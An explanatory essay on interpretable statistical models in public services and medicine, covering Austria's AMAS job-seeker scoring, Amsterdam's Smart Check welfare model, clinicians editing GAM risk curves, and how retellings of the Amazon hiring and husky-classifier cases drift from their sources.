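The Public Employment Service Austria (AMS) began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, or AMAS, in 2016. The research firm Synthesis Forschung built the model, a set of logistic regressions fitted to past cases of unemployment. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, print one of the equations in full. These are some of its weights:

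| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Employed for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| Unemployed in three or four of the past four years | +1.98 |
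| Any spell of unemployment of 180 days or more | −0.80 |

The starting value of 0.10 on the log-odds scale, a probability of 52%, applies to an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling. He does service work in a district with a good job market and has worked steadily for four years without registering as unemployed.

Now take a man and a woman who both match this description, except that each has had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. The man's score is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, and the woman's is 0.75 − 0.14 = 0.61. Their chances of finding work are

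$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.75}} \approx 67.9\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.61}} \approx 64.8\%.$$

If the woman also has care duties, her chance falls to 61.3%. A father with the same duties stays at 67.9%, because the model counts care duties only for women.

The agency used two forecasts to sort job-seekers into three groups. Those with a better than 66% chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months went into the high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. The printed equation gives the seven-month forecast, which puts the man in the high group and the woman, whose chance is three points lower, in the middle group.

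According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that people in the low group could use 90–95% of support measures but not the expensive specialised training. If the two-year equation has a similar weight for women, that weight would bring some women more help and deny others a training place, depending on which threshold they were near.

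### How much the published weights revealed

The −0.14 weight for women keeps a woman out of the high group only if an otherwise identical man would score between 66% and 69%. But men's and women's cases were divided very differently among the groups. Holl and colleagues report that, at the start of unemployment, 39% of men's cases and 21% of women's fell in the high group, with 3% and 5% in the low group. That leaves 58% of men's cases and 74% of women's in the middle. Someone who read only the weight would have badly underestimated this gap, much of which probably comes from features such as work history that differ between men and women on average.

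An accuracy test wouldn't have raised concern either. In the high range, 80% of both men and women found enough work. In the low range, 85% of men and 84% of women didn't.

Some of the other weights look stranger than the one for women. Repeated unemployment raises a person's score, so a man who matches the starting description but was unemployed in three of the past four years has an 89% chance. Seasonal work probably explains this, since a ski-lift operator may lose the same job every spring and get it back every winter. Taking part in the agency's own programmes lowers the score, by 0.21 for training and 0.43 for a subsidised job. The agency may have sent people who already had poorer prospects to these programmes, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the programmes do harm.

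The published equation was also only part of the system. The agency made forecasts on the first day, every three months for two years, and then at 30, 36 and 48 months. With two forecasts at each of these 12 dates, there could be 24 equations for people with complete records alone. Young people, migrants and people with broken work histories had separate models. In one such group in Vienna, 29% of cases were in the low range at the start and none were in the high range, but the document doesn't include the equation behind those figures.

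### The argument over the weight for women

The agency told its critics that it already used similar characteristics to define the target groups for its programmes, and that work history had the strongest influence on the score. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it had wanted to help people faster and get more of them into work. Advisers would still make the final decision. *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the responsible ministry, BMASGK, also presents the model's grouping as a proposal, and says that an outside research institute will observe how the model works in practice.

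There is a reasonable case for keeping the weight if the model is used only to forecast. If employers are less likely to hire women, an accurate forecast has to reflect that. Deleting the weight would also have moved some women from the middle group into the high group, where they would have got less support.

Allhutter, Cech and colleagues objected to the system as a whole in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). They worked from the published documentation and treated the design as a set of political choices. Their main charge, summed up in the subtitle "How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective", was that an agency under pressure to save money was using a statistical forecast to ration help. A negative weight for women matters more on this view, because the forecast would build a labour-market disadvantage into decisions about who gets public support.

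*Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the economic research institute WIFO, strengthened the critics' case against the rationing. It found no systematic evidence that programmes help people with low predicted prospects less than people with medium ones, so moving money from the first group to the second would not bring the savings the agency expected. The agency also had a problem similar to the pneumonia researchers'. It needed to know whose chances a course would improve, and reading the weights could not have shown this because AMAS forecast who would find work.

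### A ban on data-protection grounds

Austria's data protection authority opened a review on its own initiative on March 10, 2020, 18 days after Allhutter and colleagues published their paper. In August it banned the system from the start of 2021, when advisers would have had to start using it, unless the agency had a suitable legal basis by then.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, later summarised the authority's reasons. The authority thought that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling. It also thought that, because advisers might sometimes rely on the score alone, AMAS broke Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions about people. Neither reason depends on the weight for women, so the same objections would apply to a neural network that used the same data, or to a regression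 that ignored sex.

The courts then took five years to decide whether the ban was lawful:

- In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted it, because advisers had the last word.
- In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. The European Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the people who receive it rely on it heavily. The Austrian judges accepted that the agency could lawfully process the data, but they wanted to know how much advisers would depend on the result.
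- On September 1, 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency again. PPC Land reports that it found the advisers' role to be real, since they interviewed every job-seeker and could correct the score.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. That would make little practical difference, because the agency won't revive the system. Kopf said the agency had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million. A successor could easily be harder to read, since Kopf added that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

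The published weights may still have contributed to the ban indirectly. They gave critics something specific to object to, and the public argument may have prompted the authority to look into the model. The only evidence for this link is the timing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

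Lighthouse reports in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque alternatives. The model used 15 features. The city's public description of the system, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, lists information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

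A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, which had seen the plans, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop several that could introduce bias, including age. This is the clearest example of transparency changing Smart Check, but the council was objecting to the list of inputs, which a city can publish even if its model is unreadable. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, but the city continued.

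### Testing for bias and correcting it

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
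|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against people without Dutch citizenship in the first three rows, and against Dutch citizens in the last. The figures imply that staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, making one measure equal across the two groups will usually make another less equal. The staff's judgements may also have been biased, in which case none of the four measures is reliable.

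The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model did worst on nationality. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested caseworkers in the same way and found that they erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and Dutch nationals.

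The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose staff had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones. The developers could count each of the 60 non-Western problem cases as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 clean ones as 1.25, then swap the weights for the Western applications. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 problem cases and 50 clean ones, so inferring nationality from other features would not improve the model's fit to the data.

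In the city's tests, the real correction made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

### The pilot

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

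The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications had a problem, and the two sets were otherwise alike, the true odds for someone at the threshold would be

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096,$$

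or a chance of about 9%. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to have a problem. Lighthouse Reports also thinks that a higher threshold would easily have fixed this part.

The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If the error rate were higher, the same 22% difference would be less likely to arise by chance. The pilot was probably big enough to show that the correction couldn't be trusted, but not to show which group the model would treat worse in the long run.

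Sources disagree about how closely the city could compare the model with human reviewers. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says a direct comparison was impossible because the model had replaced the old process.

The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the system, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that the city was going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased.

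### What could a reader have found?

None of these accounts describes anyone discovering Smart Check's bias by reading its curves, which is unsurprising, because a reader would also need to know who the applicants are. Suppose the curve for addresses adds 0.5 to the score of anyone with four or more on file, which an investigator might find sensible. If 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 15% of Dutch applicants have that many, the curve raises the average score by 0.2 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.075 for Dutch applicants.

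Leaving out sensitive features therefore made the model less revealing than Austria's, where anyone could see the weight for women and argue about it.

Reading the model was even less useful for predicting the pilot's results. The reweighted model looked fair in testing and biased on live applications, but it was the same model with the same curves. Either the applicants or the staff's judgements had changed, and only a live trial could show the effect.

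While repairing the model, the developers could have compared its curves before and after reweighting to see which features had been standing in for nationality, then asked an experienced caseworker whether those features were worth keeping. The published accounts don't mention anyone doing this. They do show that openness helped outsiders, since the journalists could run an invented applicant through the model and see what affected the score.

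### The five questions for both systems

| Question | Austria's AMAS | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone read the model? | Yes, although the 2018 document prints only one of its equations. | Yes. The city also gave several versions to journalists. |
| Did reading it reveal the fault? | It revealed the weight for women, which the agency defended. It couldn't show whether the programmes helped the people who would get them. | No. Output tests found the first bias and the pilot found the second. |
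| Did a decision change? | Yes. The authority banned the system in 2020, and the agency won't revive it even though it won in court. | Yes. The city reweighted the model in response to tests, then stopped the project in 2023. |
| Was the reading the reason? | No. The ban rested on the legal basis and on automated decisions. Criticism of the weights may have prompted the review. | No. The pilot's results were the reason, though the list of features had led to earlier changes. |
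| Who says so? | The developers' documentation and a published court judgment, which are about as good as evidence gets. | The official who stopped it, the city's register entry, and journalists with access to the models and test results. |

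## Developers' reports of reading and editing their models

Amsterdam's developers repaired Smart Check before the city abandoned it. People who build readable models usually report repairs like this rather than abandonment. A doctor or an analyst looks at the model's curves, changes any that is wrong for the purpose, and keeps the rest. The standard example again uses the 1990s pneumonia data, which Caruana and his co-authors returned to in 2015 with a model that was easy to edit.

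### What the 2015 model had learned

The GA2M had 56 terms. Each of the 46 features had one, and the other ten were heat maps for pairs of features, which the software had picked from 1,035 candidates. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. They wrote that both terms should be removed or edited if further investigation confirmed this.

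These effects weren't small. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, trained another GAM on the same data. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%, asthma alone lowers the prediction to 9.0%. A patient with all three conditions would have odds of about

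$$0.124 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.82 \approx 0.057,$$

or a risk of 5.4%. The famous asthma rule was therefore not even the largest problem of its kind in the data.

Caruana wrote in 2017 that the team had missed the effects of chest pain and heart disease because the rule learner produced no rules about them. That may be right, but the learner produced 738 rules, so someone could also have overlooked a rule about them. With a GAM, anyone could have looked up the curve for chest pain.

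Reading the model also revealed faults that editing could not fix. Caruana and colleagues checked the data because the heart-rate curve looked strange, and they found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently every normal rate had been recorded as zero. If a hospital entered a healthy patient's real heart rate of 70, the model would have to score a value that was absent from its training data.

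### Three ways to change a curve

The simplest edit is to set a term to zero. Because a GAM's curves are centred on zero, this barely shifts the average prediction. Take the invented hospital from earlier, where 6% of 100 asthmatic patients died and 11% of 900 others did, for a total of 105 deaths. The gap between the groups is 0.66 on the log-odds scale, and a model can store it in two ways:

| | Score with asthma | Score without asthma | Everyone's risk after deletion | Predicted deaths |
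|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not centred | −0.66 | 0 | 11.0% | 110 |
| Centred | −0.59 | +0.07 | 10.4% | 104 |

Deleting the uncentred term raises the asthmatic patients' predicted risk and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the model predicts too many deaths. Deleting the centred term also raises the asthmatic patients' predicted risk, but it slightly lowers everyone else's. The average log-odds then stays the same, while the average probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point, because averaging log-odds is not quite the same as averaging probabilities.

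A person can also redraw a term, for example by giving asthma a positive score, though a doctor has to supply the number.

The third method makes a curve monotone, so that it only rises or only falls. Suppose the age curve gives +0.50 to 300 patients aged 90 to 94, +0.52 to 80 patients aged 95 to 99 and +0.10 to 20 patients aged 100 or more. Isotonic regression, the usual technique, replaces the scores of neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order with their weighted average. The two oldest groups average 0.436, which is lower than the 0.50 before it, so all three groups are merged at 0.484. This raises the centenarians' score a lot and lowers the other scores slightly. An editor who didn't want to lower anyone's predicted risk could instead give the centenarians the +0.52 of the group before them.

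These edits take one line of code in InterpretML, a free software package from Microsoft. Its documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that making a feature's curve monotone doesn't change the heat maps that include that feature. The pneumonia GA2M had heat maps for age with cancer and age with breathing rate, so making the age curve monotone wouldn't guarantee that predicted risk rose with age for every patient.

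### Why developers keep a suspect feature until after training

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends leaving a suspect feature such as asthma in the data, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then editing the model, rather than removing the feature before training.

Suppose that 60 of the hospital's 100 asthmatic patients and 90 of its 900 other patients wheeze, and that wheezing itself does not affect survival. A logistic regression trained on both features assigns the whole effect to asthma and gives wheezing a weight of zero. Deleting the asthma term then removes the problem.

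Now suppose the developers delete asthma first. Of the 150 patients who wheeze, 40% have asthma, so their death rate is

$$0.4 \times 6\% + 0.6 \times 11\% = 9.0\%,$$

compared with 10.8% for patients who don't wheeze. The model learns a weight of about −0.20 for wheezing. It again treats many asthmatic patients as low-risk, and a reader looking for asthma won't find it.

Keeping the feature doesn't always solve the problem, though. In *Monotone models*, a discussion on InterpretML's development site, Garve trained an explainable boosting machine on invented data that contained two copies of one feature. The model split the effect equally between them, so deleting one copy's term would have left half the effect in the model. Real features are rarely exact copies, but a developer who deletes the asthma term should also check the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease.

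Developers can also require a curve to be monotone during training. In the same discussion, Caruana said he was wary of this because, if two features are copies of each other and a developer constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint. The constrained curve then looks fine, but the model's predictions still contain the pattern the developer wanted to prevent.

Garve objected that editing a model after training only alters what it has learned, which felt "kind of hacky". InterpretML now offers both methods, and its developers generally recommend editing after training.

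### Editing with a doctor on the call

Wang, Kale and colleagues built an editor called GAM Changer so that people who don't write code could make these changes (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). A user selects part of a curve and raises, flattens or smooths it. The screen shows how the edit changes accuracy and which kinds of patients it affects. It also lists every edit, and the user can reverse them.

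A doctor on the team used it on a model that predicted whether a child in hospital would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children. The doctor made seven edits to three curves while three researchers watched over a video call.

One problem was a dip in risk for temperatures of 103–104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, delaying treatment until after the period covered by the model. A child in that range could have looked healthier than a child with a slightly lower fever, so the doctor flattened the dip. The doctor said that taking such behaviour out of a model was "deeply safer".

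The risk curve fluctuated as breathing rates rose above normal, and the doctor had to choose how to edit it. The doctor thought a long flat stretch of the curve was real, because moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. Drawing a straight line through the fluctuations would have erased that stretch, so the doctor chose the monotone tool, which kept most of it.

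The doctor also raised the risk for children with extremely low blood pressure, though most of those readings were probably errors. In a sepsis model, a false alarm is usually better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate-cancer screening model differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

Wang and colleagues describe edits only to age and asthma in a later review of the pneumonia data with a doctor, although the review was a good chance to address all three suspicious conditions. After discussing each edit with a doctor and two colleagues, a researcher set asthma's effect to zero, smoothed a jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, and removed a sharp fall in risk after 100.

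The edit for centenarians affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the editor. It made two more predictions wrong, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004. A change that small is very weak evidence of whether the edit was good, especially because the test records contain the same pattern that the team considered misleading.

### When the fault is in the treatment

Some strange curves may be evidence of a problem in medical practice. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, and Lengerich and colleagues looked for signs of this in the curves.

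Suppose untreated patients' risk of death rises steadily from 8% at a blood level of 2.5 to 12% at 3.5, and treatment holds it at 8%. If doctors start treatment at 3.5, a patient at 3.4 is in more danger than a patient at 3.6. Among 1,000 patients spread evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, the average excess risk is two percentage points, so about 20 die who would have lived if treatment had started at 2.5. A GAM shows this as a sudden drop in risk at 3.5. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve rises to a peak and then falls.

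Lengerich and colleagues wrote statistical tests to find both shapes automatically, then applied them to three sets of intensive-care records from one American hospital, spanning about three decades. In the newest set, the risk of death was highest for patients with a creatinine level of 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell at higher levels, where kidney function is normally worse. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, increased sharply at 3 and again at 6. Two standard scores for severe illness also have a cut-off at 3.5.

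The researchers didn't edit a model in response. They suggest that doctors consider giving more patients with moderately high creatinine the care that sicker patients already get. Smoothing the curve would have made the model safer for deciding who needs care, but would also have hidden the reason to look at the threshold.

Earlier dialysis would not necessarily help. Some patients with very high creatinine have lived with kidney failure for years, and may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just started to fail. *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated 8,000 excess deaths a year from this pattern in the United States. The main text of the 2025 article omits that figure and calls for prospective studies to establish cause.

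In the newest records, jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out, though one at 80 remained. A model edited to suit one decade's medical practice may therefore need different edits in the next.

### Has every medical model learned six wrong things?

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong". By "wrong" he meant patterns that are true in the data but unsuitable for the model's purpose.

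Nobody could check this for every model, since many are opaque, but the published examples fit it fairly well. The sepsis model needed seven edits, and the pneumonia model had three suspicious conditions as well as its odd curves for age and heart rate. However, researchers are more likely to publish a model with interesting faults, and all of these examples come from Caruana and his collaborators.

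Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), a separate team at University Hospital Münster in Germany, provide a better check. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, they trained an explainable boosting machine to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Two senior doctors and the model's developer read all 85 terms in four hours, found problems in 33 and removed 18.

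The doctors' best discovery was that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure for a blood-clotting test in 2019, so what the model had learned from older results no longer applied. They removed five curves for this reason. Someone who knew the hospital could spot this problem quickly from the plots.

Many of the other removals were less impressive. The team most often removed a term because they couldn't interpret it, as with all five heat maps. Removing the 18 terms raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.680, but the model had already scored 0.681 before the developers added the heat maps. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to have come from removing the heat maps rather than the other 13 terms.

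Hegselmann and colleagues report that most terms had at least a partial problem, and that they struggled to decide which ones were bad enough to remove. They expected that another group of doctors would make different choices. They also report that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and to trust the algorithm more when a curve was hard to understand.

Caruana's "half a dozen" is therefore plausible as a rough guide, but the number depends heavily on how strict the person reading the model is. If he is right, it also explains why teams usually repair their models, since a team that abandoned every model with a fault like the asthma rule would never finish one.

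### Has anyone used an edited model?

The published case studies mostly stop before the edited model reaches a patient:

| Model | Who read it | What they changed | Use after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 2015 | Caruana and colleagues | They proposed edits but reported none | None reported |
| Pneumonia, 2022 | A doctor and three researchers | Age and asthma | None reported |
| Sepsis, 2022 | A doctor and three researchers | Temperature, breathing rate and blood pressure | Planned at a large hospital |
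| Return to intensive care, 2022 | Two doctors and the developer | Removed 18 of 85 terms | None reported |

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that the normal process is "We clean up the model and then we deploy it", but he didn't name a hospital. It is hard to find any named hospital, insurer or lender that has described deploying an edited model, even in reports from 2025 and 2026.

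Recent medical papers contain many more demonstrations. For example, *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and *Accuracy is not enough* test explainable boosting machines for emergency departments. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found that 64 studies used an explanation method, but few connected the results to treatment decisions or doctors' behaviour.

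In another 2026 project, at the University of California, San Francisco, an AI agent searches medical records for useful predictors. Doctors then correct its errors and choose which predictors to keep. HospiMedica's *AI Framework Helps Clinicians Create Trustworthy Risk Prediction Tools* describes the resulting models as simple and transparent. According to *Human AI Co Design Refines Clinical Prediction Models*, the system still needs prospective testing before clinical use.

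The best evidence of routine editing comes from people who build models for companies. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance. All seven had seen curves that made no sense, and many had to fix them. One automatically smoothed curves and made them monotone, and reported that this improved accuracy once the models were in use. At another's workplace, a legal compliance team inspected each model's behaviour and decided which features could stay.

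Lenders have a practical reason to do this, because in the United States they must tell applicants why they were rejected. A participant in Garve's discussion pointed out that a U-shaped curve for debt could force a lender to explain that an applicant's debt was both too high and too low.

These accounts suggest that lending developers often change their models after reading them, and that outsiders rarely hear about it. The accounts are anonymous, and Wang and colleagues recruited the interviewees through InterpretML's website, so all seven already used GAMs. The accounts can't show how common this is among developers in general.

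### Who decides what is wrong?

Caruana co-wrote most of the studies that promote editing, and several of his co-authors built the software. The Münster study is some evidence that people other than the toolmakers find editing useful. The data scientists' accounts are further evidence, because these data scientists were already changing their models by other means before GAM Changer existed.

The objection that an edit may remove something true is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues asked the seven data scientists to try the editor on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model gave borrowers with almost no debt a slightly worse score than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying it.

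They disagreed about what to do next. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't "punish people with no debt". Another left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. The lender's decisions would therefore depend partly on who edited the model. One of the two who raised the score also worried that anybody with access to such a tool could add whatever relationship they wanted.

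A record of edits makes this kind of abuse easier to catch, and one data scientist thought it would be useful to auditors, though they couldn't use it to determine which version is right. Another data scientist preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, because this felt more "objective". But choosing a model because its curves look right also relies on the developer's judgement, and it leaves less of a record than an edit with a note attached.

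Choosing not to edit a model also carries risk, and leaving the asthma term in place could kill patients. The strongest evidence for an edit would be that patients did better with the edited model than with the original. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the sepsis model's performance in the hospital over time, which would at least show how it worked on new patients.

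## How the stories change in retelling

Most people probably learn about the asthma rule or Amazon's résumé tool from a sentence or two in someone else's paper, lecture or news article. Thirteen such retellings, three of the pneumonia case and ten of the Amazon case, show what people tend to leave out. They came from ordinary web searches, so they show the kinds of mistake people make but not how common each one is. The comparison covers only the passage where each retelling sums up the case, and some of the news articles may add more further down.

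### Three versions of the pneumonia story

In the original account, a rule learner produced the asthma rule, and the team inferred that the neural network had learned it too. Any harm to patients was hypothetical.

Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, write that regression models revealed the pattern. The project's logistic regression had learned it, but Caruana says the team found it another way. The paper also introduces the case with a warning about "life threatening consequences", so a reader could easily conclude that patients had been hurt.

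An economics paper, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), names the right model but reports that the researchers "chose to deploy" logistic regression. The 2015 paper can naturally be read that way, but none of the project's own papers describes such a deployment.

In 2021 course slides on the paper by Caruana and colleagues, Nikhil Verma and Deepkamal Gill credit the asthma rule to "another study". They also list pregnant women alongside asthmatic patients as less likely to die, though the paper mentions pregnancy only as a hypothetical example of what a neural network might have learned.

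| Retelling | Which model held the rule? | Was a model deployed? | Were patients harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, 2018 | Regression models | Not stated | Suggested by the introduction |
| Verma and Gill, 2021 | Rule learner, in "another study" | Logistic regression "used" | No |
| *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025 | Rule learner | Yes, logistic regression | No |

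Some of the simplification began in the original paper. In their introduction, Caruana and colleagues say the team dropped the network because it might contain other faults, even though the asthma problem was fixable. On the next page, they write that the asthma term "prevented clinical trials" with the network, so someone who repeats only this version is still quoting the paper correctly.

### Ten versions of the Amazon story

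Dastin reported that Amazon's tool gave some résumés lower scores, and that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. In three of the ten retellings, the tool rejects women. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes a tool that "was rejecting women candidates". In *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the tool "filtered out" graduates of women's colleges. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), as quoted by the National Law Review, describes a hiring tool that "rejected women applicants".

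None of the ten retellings mentions that the tool also recommended unqualified people, although Dastin's sources gave its near-random results as the reason for shutting it down. Silicon Republic's *It turns out Amazon's AI hiring tool discriminated against women* (2018) attributes the closure directly to bias. So does a French-language study, *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), though it uses a verb form that marks the claim as unconfirmed. Others, such as The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026), say that Amazon scrapped the tool *after* it penalised women. That is true, but most readers will infer that Amazon scrapped it for that reason.

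The summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, departs furthest from Dastin on this point. In its version, executives lost confidence that the tool "could be made reliably fair or interpretable". Dastin wrote only that they lost hope for the project, and the one person in his article who raised interpretability was an outside academic. The site gives the entry a credibility rating of four out of five, which it takes from the article's publisher, Reuters. The rating therefore applies to Dastin's article, but it appears above a summary that adds a claim he didn't make.

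Two articles published within a day of Dastin's Reuters report mention its five unnamed sources, but none of the later retellings do. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool after it showed bias against women* (2018) credits Reuters and the five sources correctly. Silicon Republic describes them as machine-learning specialists who worked on the hiring algorithms. Dastin said only that they were familiar with the project, so Silicon Republic makes them sound like better witnesses than he claimed.

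Retellings also change the dates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes the penalty accurately but calls it "the 2018 Amazon case", after the year of the news report. Cross (2026), in *AI Bias Against Women Scales Existing Inequalities*, says Amazon scrapped the tool in 2018, at least a year after the company disbanded the team. Cross's article opens with a note about repairing the page's formatting, which suggests that a language model wrote or edited part of it.

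| Retelling | Did the tool reject applicants? | Reason for closure | Unnamed sources mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Republic, 2018 | No | Bias | Yes, as five specialists |
| Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2018 | No | Bias, by implication | Yes |
| People Matters | Yes | Bias, by implication | No |
| White House, 2022 | Yes | Closure not mentioned | No |
| *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, 2025 | No | Closure not mentioned | No |
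| *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques*, 2025 | No | Bias | No |
| *Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026 | Yes | Bias, by implication | No |
| The AI Downside, 2026 | No | Bias, by implication | No |
| Longterm Wiki, 2026 | No | Doubts about fairness and interpretability | No |
| Cross, 2026 | No | Bias, by implication | No |

### The husky classifier was meant to be bad

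People often repeat these cases alongside one about a program that supposedly distinguished wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow. The program existed, but its makers gave it this fault on purpose.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by showing which parts of the input mattered most, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained a classifier on 20 photographs they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

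They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

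| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped people name the fault. Their effect on trust is harder to judge, because 17 students didn't trust the classifier to begin with, and showing students a picture of highlighted snow before asking the same question again was a strong hint. The study also had no comparison group that just looked at the photographs for longer.

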